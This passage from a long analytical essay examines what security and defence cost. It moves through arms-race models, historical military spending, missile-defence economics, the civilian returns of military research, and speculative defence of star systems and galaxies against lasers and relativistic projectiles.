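The cases of unification are less convincing. Japan broke up into hundreds of warlord states in the fifteenth century, and their castles made conquest slow. Standing armies and siege cannon then allowed three successive leaders to unify the country by 1600, and two and a half centuries of peace followed. In China, siege engines and professional armies helped the state of Qin conquer all its rivals between 230 and 221 BC. Both cases fit the claim that stronger offence can end a long rivalry, but not the claim that it makes wars smaller. By the end of China's Warring States period, the two largest states had armies numbering in the millions, according to a figure Bressler, Trager and Dafoe take from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. Armies grew as offence improved, perhaps because the same administrative reforms made both possible.

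Unification did not bring peace right away either. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who completed the conquest of Japan in 1590, had a quarter of a million soldiers and no enemies left at home. He sent them to Korea in 1592, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The Qin dynasty fell about fifteen years after it unified China, and more civil war followed before the prosperous Han dynasty.

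Another problem is that nobody has an independent figure for k in any of these wars. Fearon, in a 1995 version of his paper quoted by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, proposes judging the balance by the wars themselves, taking long wars of attrition as evidence that defence dominates and short, decisive ones as evidence that offence does. By that measure, offensive advantage shortens wars by definition, and no historical case could count against the claim.

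Hideyoshi's idle army is an example of what political scientists call **costly peace**. In 1993, Robert Powell modelled how states choose between military and civilian spending. The idea that an armed peace can become so expensive that war looks better goes back at least to Kant. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) develops this idea into a general explanation in which some wars happen because both sides expect to be worse off under peace than at war. The costs of peace can come from arming, which Coe uses to explain the Iraq War, or from sanctions or the extraction of tribute.

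Nazi Germany is a more extreme case. Its military spending rose from 1% of national product in 1933 to 20% in 1938, and from 1935 shortages led many German cities to ration butter and meat. Friedrich Fromm, a senior army administrator, warned that completing rearmament without going to war would have dire economic consequences. This supports one step in Fearon's argument, that heavy arming makes peace less attractive, but not the whole loop, because Hitler was arming for conquest. None of the cases that Bressler, Trager and Dafoe describe shows two states that wanted only to deter each other going to war because deterrence had become too expensive.

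### Buying shields instead of weapons

So far, the same arms have served for attack and defence. Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separated the two. In their model, people divide their resources between production, weapons that can only take and fortifications that can only protect. A simplified version goes as follows. If someone owns property worth G and has fortifications h, an attacker with weapons x takes the share x/(x + kh). The attacker's first unit of weapons brings in G/(kh). If that is no more than 1, the unit isn't worth buying, so the owner is safe with fortifications of

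h = G/k

This is V/r from the small example near the start, with k in place of r. If an attack would destroy half of the property, half that amount would be enough.

Grossman and Kim's model can settle into what they call a nonaggressive equilibrium, in which nobody buys weapons and all property is completely secure. People still have to keep spending on fortifications, because others would arm themselves if the fortifications were removed. An observer who saw no armies or theft might wrongly think the fortifications were unnecessary.

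Whether this remains a permanent expense depends partly on how long the shields last. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models arms that pile up from one period to the next and never wear out. An attacker needs k times the defender's arms to win, and each state can build one unit before the other reacts. Both states therefore build until neither could win by adding one more unit unanswered, which happens at the first whole number above 1/(k − 1). That is 101 units if k is 1.01, 3 units if k is 1.5, and a single unit if k is 3 or more. Then they stop. At k = 1, they never stop, and the race is permanent. (If building up to a stable level would cost too much, they fight at the outset.)

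A defensive advantage can turn an endless expense into a single payment. Some of the expense continues if the stockpile needs upkeep, which Fearon leaves as an extension. If a twentieth of the stockpile wears out every period, the states have to replace that much every period, forever.

Slow detection also increases the number of units a state needs. If a rival could build j units before anyone noticed, the same reasoning would require more than j/(k − 1) units. With k = 100 and a thousand units built in secret, the state would need at least 11. Fearon also finds that when one state wants conquest and the other wants only security, the second should expect to end up with more arms. The greedy state has no reason to build a large army that won't win it anything, but its neighbour can't risk being conquered.

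The ratio k may also shift as both sides spend more, first towards the attacker and then towards the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found this pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit flaws in software.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and that attacker and defender each find any given flaw with the same probability. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If both search so little that they find each flaw with probability 0.1%, the attacker succeeds about 10% of the time. At 1%, it succeeds 63% of the time, and at 50% almost always. If both search even more, the attacker's chances fall because the defender misses fewer flaws. At 99%, the attacker succeeds 63% of the time, and at 99.9% about 10%.

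If security between powers works like this, they might have to spend a great deal before defence becomes cheap. Partial disarmament would also be risky, because two heavily defended powers that cut their spending in half could end up in the range where attackers do best. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe's result comes from two kinds of conflict on Earth, and it is far from clear that attacks on star systems would involve anything like a limited supply of weak points.

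### Enemies who count the cost and enemies who don't

Spending G/k is not enough against an enemy that will attack no matter how much it has to spend. To stop such an attack, a defender has to be able to withstand the enemy's whole budget B, which requires spending B/k.

Suppose a power has resources of 100 and faces enemies that have 100 each. It owns something worth 50 to them, and k is 100.

| What the enemies want | Defence needed against one | Defence needed against fifty |
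|---|---|---|
| A prize worth 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Victory at any price | 1 | 50 |

The number of enemies makes no difference in the first row. Fifty attackers acting together have only one prize to share, so they won't spend more than 50 between them. In the second row, every additional enemy adds its full budget. A defender with a hundredfold advantage would have to spend half of everything it has against fifty determined enemies, and all of it against a hundred. If every power in a civilization of n equal powers prepared for all of the others to attack it at once, each would spend a share (n − 1)/k on shields, and an increase in the number of powers could cancel any improvement in technology.

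That is probably too pessimistic. Fifty enemies can't send everything they own against one target without exposing themselves to each other, and if each has to keep half of its resources at home, the defender needs 25 units instead of 50. But if a single enemy stockpiles weapons for ten periods before attacking, stopping it takes 10 units instead of 1. The defender can stockpile shields over the same ten periods, so waiting only helps the attacker if weapons last longer in storage than shields do.

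Uncertainty about k pushes spending up in either case. Suppose the defender of the prize worth 50 thinks k is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. It needs a defence of either 5 or 0.05. The average of those is about 2.5, which is what it would need if it knew that k was 20. Using the average k of 505 would give only about 0.1. A power that can't risk losing would spend the full 5, ten times as much as if it knew that k was 100. Against fifty determined enemies, the same uncertainty means that it needs either 5 units or 500, and 500 is more than it has.

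The attacker's beliefs matter too, because deterrence works only if the attacker expects to lose. If k is really 100 but a would-be conqueror thinks it is 20, the defender needs 2.5 units to deter it, five times what it would need to win. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe note that governments have often underestimated the defender's advantage, and they list six invasions that the attackers expected to be quick but that turned into years of attrition, from Japan's attack on Korea in 1592 to Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980. A defender could save money by showing a rival how good its shields are, but this may also help the rival find a way around them.

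A strong defensive advantage should therefore sharply cut spending among powers that want gains, can estimate k reasonably well and can see what the others are building. Weapons would no longer be worth building, and the shields that replaced them could be small. Among powers that fear ruinous attacks from many directions, most of the spending would just move from weapons to shields. Real cases would probably fall between these two, with most rivals open to deterrence and a few not. If only one of the fifty enemies would attack regardless of the consequences, 1 unit of defence is enough when k is 100, even if nobody knows which enemy it is. If five of them might act together and k might be as low as 10, a cautious power would again spend half of its resources.

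## What have arms and shields cost in practice?

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), which compiles figures for most countries. That was $352 per person and 2.5% of world output, the highest share since 2009. Spending has risen for eleven years in a row, and by 41% over the past decade after inflation. More than half of that increase only kept pace with economic growth, since military spending rose from 2.2% to 2.5% of output.

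Countries differ far more from each other than the world average differs from year to year.

| Country | Arms burden in 2016 | Arms burden in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% |
| Algeria | 5.7% | 8.8% |
| Israel | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Japan | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Switzerland | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Mexico | 0.5% | 0.7% |

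Ukraine's real burden is higher than 40%, because SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor. Military budgets also leave out some security costs, such as the wages conscripts could have earned elsewhere, but they cover some internal policing and some research that has civilian uses.

### The Cold War and the peace dividend

Today's burdens are lower than those of the Cold War. The United States spent about 14% of its output on defence at the height of the Korean War, about 9% during the Vietnam War and about 6% in the mid-1980s. Soviet figures are much less certain, because planners set the prices and kept most of the budget secret. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent around 15% to 17% of its output on defence in the 1980s, and some other estimates are higher.

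The CIA also thought that the Soviet economy was roughly half the size of the American one. If so, the two rivals were spending broadly similar amounts on arms, but the spending took more than twice as large a share of the Soviet economy. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model predicts this pattern for a rich power and a poor one.

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American military spending fell to about 3% of output by the end of the decade, and world military spending dropped by roughly a third from its late-1980s peak. Germany's spending fell below 2% of output and did not exceed that level again until 2025. This "peace dividend" came without a world government, but it came because one of the two main rivals fell apart, which a civilization can't plan on. Even with no serious rival left, the United States still spent 3% of its output on its military.

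All of these burdens are well below what the simplest contest models imply, where two equal powers with r = 1 spend half of all resources on arms. The most likely reason is that nobody could seize most of what a modern economy produces. In a version of the model where only part of output can be seized, ten equal powers would spend 2.5% on arms if that part were about 3% and r were 1. With r = 0.2, it would have to be about 13%.

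The American record also favors the ratio form of the contest over the difference form, in which growth raises the arms burden unless arms become less effective. The American economy is several times larger than it was in 1953, but its arms burden is less than a quarter of what it was. This evidence isn't decisive, because nuclear weapons and the end of the Cold War changed the contest over the same period.

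### How spending responds to danger

Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, measured how much countries spend in response to threats, using data on 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They first used the characteristics of each pair of countries to estimate how likely a country was to enter a fatal dispute, meaning a military confrontation with another state in which somebody dies. They then related military spending to this predicted risk, because comparing spending directly with wars would be misleading when war raises spending and spending may prevent war. Their estimates allowed for arms races, the spending of friendly countries, actual fighting, civil war, democracy and national output.

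A rise of one percentage point in the yearly risk of a fatal dispute was associated with a 3% increase in the military budget. A country that spends 2.5% of its output on the military would spend about 3.4% if its risk rose by ten percentage points. By the same estimate, a country that eliminated a 10% risk would cut its military budget by only about a quarter.

The other three quarters may still be related to security competition. In Grossman and Kim's model, for example, nobody ever attacks, but everyone still has to pay for fortifications. The study estimates how spending varies with risk among countries that already have armies and whose neighbours do too. No country in the sample had a higher authority to protect it, so we can't use the data to estimate what such a country would spend.

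### Frequent wars in a defensive age

The offense-defense balance should affect spending too, but it is very hard to measure by looking at weapons, for three reasons Fearon gives in his 1997 paper. Several innovations usually arrive together, with no obvious way to add up their effects. The same innovation can favour attack for one state and defence for another. Many weapons are also useful for both. In the 1970s, analysts thought that defenders had the advantage on a front in Germany full of tanks, although tanks are often said to have given attackers the advantage in the 1930s. Fearon argues that Germany had learned to use tanks before its opponents did, which made Germany stronger without necessarily making attack easier than defence.

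His alternative is to judge the balance by how long and how decisive wars were. By that measure, it favored defense more from 1648 to 1789, when armies spent years besieging fortified towns, than from 1815 to 1913, when a few battles could settle a war. The figures come from the political scientist Jack Levy's dataset.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
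| Wars between great powers, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | about 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

Great powers fought each other more than three times as often when defence was stronger. Fearon thinks this was partly because a strong defence made war safe for the people who started it. A king could fight over a border town with little fear that an enemy army would reach his capital, and no major-power monarch lost his throne after a war between 1648 and the French Revolution. But between 1815 and 1975, 44% of the regimes that started a war and lost it were violently replaced within about three years.

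The comparison of deaths is weaker than it looks, because extending the second period by a few years would include the First World War, which killed some 8 million soldiers, and reverse the result. The difference in how often great powers fought would remain, but the second period has only four such wars, and diplomacy and the basis of royal authority changed along with the weapons. Still, the evidence casts doubt on the idea that war will be rare when conquest is hard. In a current example, the war in Ukraine has become a war of attrition, which Fearon treats as a sign of defensive advantage, and the defender is spending at least 40% of its output on the war.

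### What a shield costs

Missile defence is the nearest thing on Earth to the shields a spacefaring power might build. In 1985, when the Reagan administration was planning a shield against Soviet missiles, its arms control adviser Paul Nitze said any such system had to be "cost effective at the margin" (quoted in Costlow 2022, *A Curious Criterion*). Adding defence had to be cheap enough that the other side would have no incentive to overcome it by adding offence. In the terms used earlier, k has to be greater than 1 for the next dollar each side spends, whatever it was for earlier dollars.

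A defence that fails the test can still be worth buying, because a city is worth far more than the missile aimed at it. Costlow, a critic of the criterion, points out that Nitze wrote it for systems that nobody had developed yet. But an attacker who can cancel each addition to a shield for less than the addition cost has good reason to do so, and then both sides have spent more and neither is safer.

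In September 2026, Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, modelled the cost of interceptors that orbit the Earth and ram missiles whose engines are still burning. The main difficulty is that orbiting interceptors can't hover. At any moment, most are over the wrong part of the planet, so the defender has to buy many for each one within reach of a launch. The number in orbit for each one in reach is called the absentee ratio.

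The geometry is simple in outline. An interceptor with speed v and t seconds to act can cover a circle of radius vt. If R is the Earth's radius and z is the fraction of its surface between the northern and southern limits of the defended zone, keeping one interceptor in reach of a launch site takes about

N = 4zR²/(vt)²

interceptors, and stopping several missiles fired together from that site takes N for each of them. Time matters so much because it enters as a square. Halving t means buying four times as many interceptors.

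The table applies this formula to missiles launched from as far north as North Korea. It assumes interceptors that travel at 4 km/s and set off 30 seconds after the missile is launched. Each interceptor costs $1.3 million, which Stein and colleagues chose as a best case for the defender. The price of each attacking missile, $100 million, is invented.

| Time before the missile is out of reach | Interceptors per missile | Their cost | Attacker's cost per $1 of defence (k) |
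|---|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 21 | $28 million | $3.60 |
| 245 seconds | 150 | $190 million | $0.51 |
| 190 seconds | 270 | $350 million | $0.29 |
| 100 seconds | 1,400 | $1.8 billion | $0.05 |
| 60 seconds | 7,700 | $10 billion | $0.01 |

Only the first row passes Nitze's test. The physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller used its 600-second figure in 1990, when they argued that interceptors would be cost-effective against the Soviet SS-18 missile. Stein and colleagues calculate that the SS-18's engines burn for only about 245 to 264 seconds. The missile takes longer to release its warheads, but if it is intercepted late, many of them will already have been released.

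The attacker can also force the defender to buy more interceptors by building missiles that burn out faster. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated that a missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were 5% heavier. Cutting the burn time from 190 seconds to 100 would require five times as many interceptors. The attacker could instead shoot at the satellites. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put the cost ratio at about 40 to 1 in favour of small ground-launched weapons against undefended interceptors.

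Stein and colleagues find that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the scenario, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Assigning one interceptor to each missile leaves no room for a miss, and assigning two doubles the number needed. About a fifth of the satellites would fall out of orbit or fail every year, so replacing them would be a permanent expense.

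Official estimates for Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, are higher per missile. The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, puts the cost of a system with the capabilities he asked for at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, 60% of it for interceptors in space. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) gives the details: 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, with nearly 1,600 replacements a year, to engage ten missiles launched at almost the same time. At that rate, being able to engage an eleventh would take another 780 satellites and $17 billion before any replacements. (The Pentagon's own estimate for Golden Dome is $185 billion, possibly for a much more limited design.)

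These ratios are worst for the defender when the missiles all come from one place. A constellation big enough to counter the densest missile field also covers other launch sites at similar latitudes without more satellites, so an attacker that spreads its missiles out loses some of its advantage.

The United States could afford the whole system. Its $1.2 trillion cost, spread over 20 years, is $60 billion a year, about 6% of American military spending in 2025 and 0.2% of economic output. But the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* cites CBO's warning that even this system could not fully counter a large attack.

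### Safety through retaliation

Since shields can't stop a large nuclear attack, nuclear powers rely on being able to hit back. According to Fearon, nuclear weapons make defence in the ordinary sense impossible but still discourage conquest. A force that can hit back can be much cheaper than a shield. In 2025 the United States allocated $9.9 billion to its new class of nuclear-armed submarines, about 1% of its military spending. The same submarines can deter several enemies at once, whereas a shield has to grow with the number of missiles that might arrive together.

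A defense-dominant civilization would have a different mix of costs, so its arms burden could be lower or higher than today's 2.5%. Good shields would remove much of the need for armies that can retake lost territory, which could lower the burden. But they would also weaken the threat of retaliation, because the attacker would have shields too. A power with many determined enemies would then need shields against all of them at once, which could cost far more than 2.5%.

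Interceptors in Earth orbit are expensive mainly because they have only a minute or a few minutes to act. But a defender who spotted a slow interstellar projectile could have years of warning.

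## How much of security spending comes back as useful technology?

A military budget overstates the cost of security if some of what it buys has other uses. The American military paid for GPS and for ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. Both proved useful outside defence, so the money was not wasted even if they did little for national security. Someone could therefore object that estimates of military spending, such as today's 2.5% of world output, don't subtract the value of these other uses, and that contest models are wrong to treat all effort as lost.

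Security spending most obviously produces wider benefits through research, because the results can spread to everyone. Some military equipment also has civilian uses, and fear of rivals may push governments to become more competent. These benefits have different causes and would not all last equally long.

### What military research has produced

The effects of government research funding are hard to measure because governments may favour industries that already have good prospects. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) addresses this by using predicted changes in defence research, which depend less on how promising an industry looks. It follows industries across OECD countries, and firms in France, to see how private research responded to earlier government funding. *Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki, 2025), a survey of the economics of rearmament, reports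 that a 10% increase in military research funding led to more than 4% more private research, so public money drew in private money instead of replacing it. However, *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) describes the productivity gains that Moretti and colleagues found as statistically significant but economically small.

In *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (2025), Antolin-Diaz and Surico got a much more optimistic result from American data covering 1890 to 2015. They tracked the economy for 15 years after news that military spending was about to rise. Productivity and private investment fell at first, then recovered and kept growing. After 15 years, each extra dollar of government spending had raised total output by $1.70 to $2.00. That total includes the dollar the government spent, so the rest of the economy gained 70 cents to a dollar. They credit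 research spending, the only kind of public spending that was still significantly higher ten years after the news.

If that is right, arms spending returns more than it costs. But the estimate is imprecise. Its average in the main version is 1.77, with a standard deviation of 0.66, so a true value near 1 is quite possible. The long-run effects also depend on the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War. They remain if any one or two of these wars are left out, but become small and statistically insignificant without all three. A permanent arms burden of 2% or 3% looks more like the rest of the period than like those wars, so the estimate may not apply to it.

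The Second World War had lasting effects on American invention. The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) made one of the largest public investments in applied research in American history. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions OSRD funded and found that this research set off the growth of technology clusters around the country, with more high-tech businesses and jobs until at least the 1970s. It also permanently shifted American invention towards the technologies OSRD had funded. However, clusters can grow partly by attracting inventors from elsewhere, and a shift towards some technologies leaves a smaller share of invention for others. The findings therefore show that wartime research can affect invention for decades, but not how much it added in total.

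Ilzetzki's research on wartime aircraft factories suggests that some of the gains came from spreading existing knowledge. Using archival records, he found that a 1% increase in demand for aircraft raised productivity by 0.4% within a year, and by more on production lines that were already close to capacity. Factories switched to line production, and by the end of the war they were contracting out more than 30% of their work hours. Car makers already used both methods. The war led aircraft makers to adopt them sooner, but an industry gains only once from catching up in this way.

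From such studies, Ilzetzki estimates that a temporary increase in military spending worth 1% of output could raise long-run productivity by 0.25%. If the gain lasted, it would repay the spending in about four years. He also expects Europe's output to grow by 0.9% to 1.5% if its military spending rises from 2% to 3.5% of output, which would cover most or all of the increase in the short run. But part of that growth may come from putting idle workers and factories to use, and a civilization can't rely on always having them. Ilzetzki also says that a permanent buildup eventually requires higher taxes.

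### The same money in civilian research

These studies mostly estimate what military spending adds compared with not spending the money. A civilization that didn't fear its neighbours could pay for research directly, so the return on civilian research is a better comparison.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimated the returns to defence and civilian research separately. They examined all the significant postwar changes in research funding at five American agencies, including the Department of Defense, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They selected those that were largely unexpected and had little to do with the state of the economy, then tracked productivity for the next 15 years. Increases in civilian research funding raised productivity after about eight years, with an implied return of 140% to 210%. Increases in defence research funding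 had no clear lasting effect on productivity.

Fieldhouse and Mertens call the defence estimates inconclusive because they varied so much. The estimates therefore don't show that the return is zero, and it may take longer than 15 years to appear. But there are good reasons to expect a lower return than from civilian research. Much military research is secret, which stops other people from building on it. Extra defence money also went mostly into developing and improving products, while extra civilian money put relatively more into basic research, which tends to have wider uses.

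Defenders of military research can reply that nobody would have paid for the civilian version. Ilzetzki argues that research with a clear mission gets political support more easily. American federal research spending fell from above 1.8% of output in the mid-1960s to 0.75% now, partly because the Cold War and the space race ended. The high return on civilian research is also partly due to rivalry, since most of the extra civilian money in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data went to NASA, which was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon. But they also found that when Congress cut deficits in recent decades, it typically cut defence research while increasing civilian research. Rivalry has therefore helped to fund research, but research budgets can grow without it. The race to the Moon also shows that rivals can compete through research without spending the money on weapons.

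The Cold War may also have been unusual in that technology flowed mainly from the military to civilians. Ilzetzki cites Feiglin (2020), who argues that armies have more often taken technology from civilians than the reverse, and that they are doing so again with drones and cybersecurity.

Research makes up only 16% of military spending in the United States and 4.5% in the European Union. If military spending as a whole did much for growth, comparisons between countries should show it, but the results conflict. Benoit (1973) found that countries that spent a larger share of GDP on the military grew faster, and a meta-analysis by Alptekin and Levine (2012) also found a positive relationship. A later meta-analysis by Yesilyurt and Yesilyurt (2019), with an updated sample, found none. Dunne and Smith (2020) found no relationship between military spending and growth or investment.

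These studies don't show that arms are free, though. Suppose two equally large economies both grow at 2% a year, but one always spends 3% of its output on arms. A study of growth rates would find no difference between them, yet people in the armed economy would have 3% less to use every year.

### Equipment with a second use

Military equipment can have peaceful uses even when there is no new technology left to discover. Beren (2025), in an essay on war between galaxies whose technology has reached its limits, points out that lasers built to move power between stars could also serve as weapons or defences. Peaceful civilizations would also want telescopes and sensor networks, for science and to guard against natural threats. Beren estimates that linked telescopes spread over about 100 times the Earth–Sun distance could pick out a region 1 kilometre wide in the Andromeda galaxy, which would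 be useful to both astronomers and militaries.

Suppose a civilization needs 100 lasers to move power and 120 to stop the worst attack it expects. If every laser can do both jobs, defence requires only 20 extra lasers, plus whatever power the civilization can't move during an attack. But if stopping the attack takes 1,000 lasers, it needs 900 extra. The saving can't exceed what the civilization would have spent on the equipment anyway, so it covers a smaller share of security spending as that spending grows.

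The equipment also has to be where it can serve other purposes. Beren imagines sensor outposts reaching hundreds of thousands or even millions of light-years out from a galaxy, where they may have few other uses. Beren also advises a cautious civilization to take the hydrogen out of its stars and burn it in moving habitats, which would give up much of the power network that made the lasers so useful in peacetime.

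Spending on defensive posture brings much less benefit outside security than spending on lasers and telescopes does. Spare factories and scattered copies of minds would also give some protection against accidents, but the extra fuel and slower communication bring no other benefit.

### Did war make better governments?

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that "war made the state, and the state made war". European rulers needed money for their armies, so they built administrations that could count people, collect taxes and borrow. They also had to bargain with the subjects they taxed. Rulers who did this badly tended to lose their territory to those who did it well. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

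Later wars also left governments with more power to tax. The United States introduced its first federal income tax during the Civil War. Marzian and Trebesch's *Guns and Butter* identified 114 surges in military spending in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022. According to the Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025), more than a decade after a surge began, tax revenues were on average still 20% to 30% higher than before, and top tax rates were about 15 percentage points higher.

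A government that can raise more tax isn't necessarily a better one, and Tilly himself compared state-building to a protection racket. Some threats do seem to have led to good policy. In Ilzetzki's account, South Korea supported its heavy and chemical industries because President Nixon had threatened to withdraw American troops. The industries grew a great deal, and Choi and Levchenko (2021) concluded that the policy left South Koreans better off. But many threatened governments have simply become more repressive.

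This benefit could in principle continue after technological progress ends, because it depends on incentives and not on discoveries. A government with nothing left to invent can still be lazy or corrupt. However, Tilly's process worked partly by eliminating states, which rarely happens where conquest isn't worthwhile. A badly run power could survive as long as it kept up its shields. Powers could also put pressure on each other without arms, for example by competing for trade and for people who are free to move.

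### The net cost before and after maturity

To illustrate roughly how much these returns might matter, suppose a power spends 3% of its output on security and a fifth of this, 0.6% of output, goes to research. The other 2.4% buys only security.

The social return on research is the extra output that society gets each year from each unit of accumulated research. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens cite an estimate of 67% for all American research, and their own estimate for civilian public research is 140% to 210%. If research loses 15% of its usefulness each year as it becomes outdated, and people discount future output by 5% a year, a unit of research with a 67% return is worth 0.67/(0.15 + 0.05), or about 3.4 units of output today.

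The table's last column compares the military budget with an alternative in which the power keeps the 2.4% and spends the 0.6% on civilian research that returns 140%. All figures except the returns are percentages of one year's output.

| Yearly return on military research | Value of the research | Net cost compared with no security spending | Net cost compared with civilian research |
|---|---|---|---|
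| 0% | 0 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 67% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 140% | 4.2 | −1.2 | 2.4 |

Military research would need a return of 100% a year to pay for the whole budget. That is well above the estimate for research in general. If research were only 4.5% of the budget, as in the European Union, the return would have to be over 400%.

If a power without enemies would spend the 0.6% of output on civilian research, the security budget costs at least 2.4% of output, unless military research has the higher return. The cost can exceed the 3% that the power spends, because the power also loses the better research it could have done. If a power without enemies wouldn't spend the 0.6% on research, the third column gives the right cost.

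At technological maturity, the return on research falls to zero in every row. A 3% burden costs the full 3%, or 2.4% if the powers stop funding pointless research and don't spend the savings on more arms. For a power whose military research had returned 67%, the net cost more than doubles or even triples, although it spends no more than before. It would still have to learn what its rivals were doing, but this knowledge has few other uses. If the power would have bought a third of its security equipment anyway for civilian work, the cost falls to between 1.6% and 2%.

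Rivalry might also bring technological maturity sooner, but over billions of years this is worth very little. By Bostrom's arithmetic, 1% of all resources is worth at least as much as avoiding a delay of 10 million years. Reaching maturity 1,000 years earlier would be worth at most 0.0001% of all resources, far less than a permanent burden of even 1.6%. People who care mainly about the next few generations would weigh this differently, because those generations would benefit from the research and would not live to bear most of the burden.

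## What would it cost to defend a star system or a galaxy?

Once a civilization has nothing left to invent, the resources it needs for defence depend mostly on physics. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) describes a war between two such civilizations, one holding the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Both are Kardashev III (K3) civilizations, meaning that each uses the energy of a whole galaxy, and neither can send anything faster than light.

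Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would need far less energy than its attacker, so the attacker would probably use more resources than it could win. He isn't a physicist and warns that he may have details wrong. Some are wrong, but his conclusion mostly survives the corrections when the rivals are whole galaxies. It is less secure when they share a galaxy.

### Three ways to attack a galaxy

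The fastest weapon is a laser. Millidge supposes that each star has a Dyson swarm, a vast number of satellites that surround it, collect its light and can turn that light into a beam. Many swarms firing at one point could deliver about 10³⁵ watts, roughly 1% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. That is enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The beam arrives without warning, and the space between galaxies is too empty to weaken it much.

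But the attacker has to aim with very old information. Light from the Milky Way takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and a beam fired from there takes just as long to arrive, so a habitat that sometimes changes course at random has had 5 million years to move and could be almost anywhere. Only the stars and whatever orbits them remain easy targets.

A relativistic kill vehicle is a projectile that travels at a large fraction of light speed and destroys by impact. At 90% of light speed, each kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, according to *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post. That is as much as a 28-megaton bomb. The projectile can search for targets on the way and steer towards them, so it can hit a moving habitat. However, the defender has time to react. Light from the launch would arrive about 280,000 years before the projectile,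 and even a projectile first noticed inside the galaxy could be decades or centuries from its target. A small sideways push is enough to make it miss, and after that it will probably never hit anything.

Invasion ships could capture territory as well as destroy it, but they have to slow down when they arrive. If they brake with rockets, they must carry the fuel all the way, and their exhaust points towards the defender, making them visible for perhaps thousands of years. A magnetic sail, which slows a ship by dragging against thin gas, would save the fuel, but Millidge expects it to be visible too. Any ships that survive must then build an industry from nothing in a galaxy where the defender already owns all the valuable resources. He therefore expects invasions only after a long bombardment.

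Self-replicating machines would reduce the resources an invasion needs. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* considers them the only weapon that could sterilize a whole galaxy from outside. If each machine makes ten copies in 5,000 years, a million machines become 10¹⁷ in about 55,000 years. The post seems to overstate the danger when it argues that a defence fails if a single machine gets through. One machine would need 30,000 years to become a million, and a defender who also watches the inside of its galaxy would have that long to find them. The attacker also has to keep the machines working for the 25 million years the journey takes at a tenth of light speed, and copying errors could produce machines that multiply without fighting.

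### Can a laser reach that far?

Every beam spreads out as it travels. Lubin (2016), in *The Search for Directed Intelligence*, gives the angle of spread for a square laser array as 2λ/d, where λ is the wavelength and d is the length of the array's side, or aperture. At a distance L, the beam therefore covers a spot about

s = 2λL/d

across. For infrared light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre sent over 2.5 million light-years (2.4 × 10²² metres), this gives:

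| Aperture | Width of the spot |
|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 9.5 million km |
| 1 million km | 47,000 km |
| 100 million km (10¹¹ m) | 470 km |
| 100 billion km (10¹⁴ m) | 0.5 km |

Millidge writes of apertures thousands of kilometres across and spots a few hundred kilometres wide, but such a spot needs an aperture tens of thousands of times larger, about 10¹¹ metres across, or two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique, points out the problem but overestimates the required aperture at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres. Millidge's own estimate is that a telescope would need an aperture of 100 Earth–Sun distances to make out 1 kilometre in Andromeda. The same law of optics governs lasers, so at the same distance a spot a few hundred times wider needs an aperture a few hundred times smaller, which gives a figure similar to 10¹¹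 metres.

An array that size would be comparable to a Dyson swarm, and Lubin associates it with a civilization that can use the power of a whole star. A K3 civilization would have the materials. It would also have to keep the emitters in step to within a fraction of a wavelength across a distance that light takes more than five minutes to cross, and nobody knows whether that is practical.

Aiming would be even harder. If the attacker's estimate of a target's speed were wrong by three billionths of a metre per second, the predicted position would be off by 470 kilometres after 5 million years. But the attacker needs less precision to hit a larger target. A Dyson swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit is 300 million kilometres across, and arrays only 160 kilometres wide could produce spots that size. If beams from enough stars delivered 10³⁵ watts there, the light would still be about a billion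 times as intense as sunlight on Earth. So the mistake about apertures doesn't remove the danger to anything large that orbits a star.

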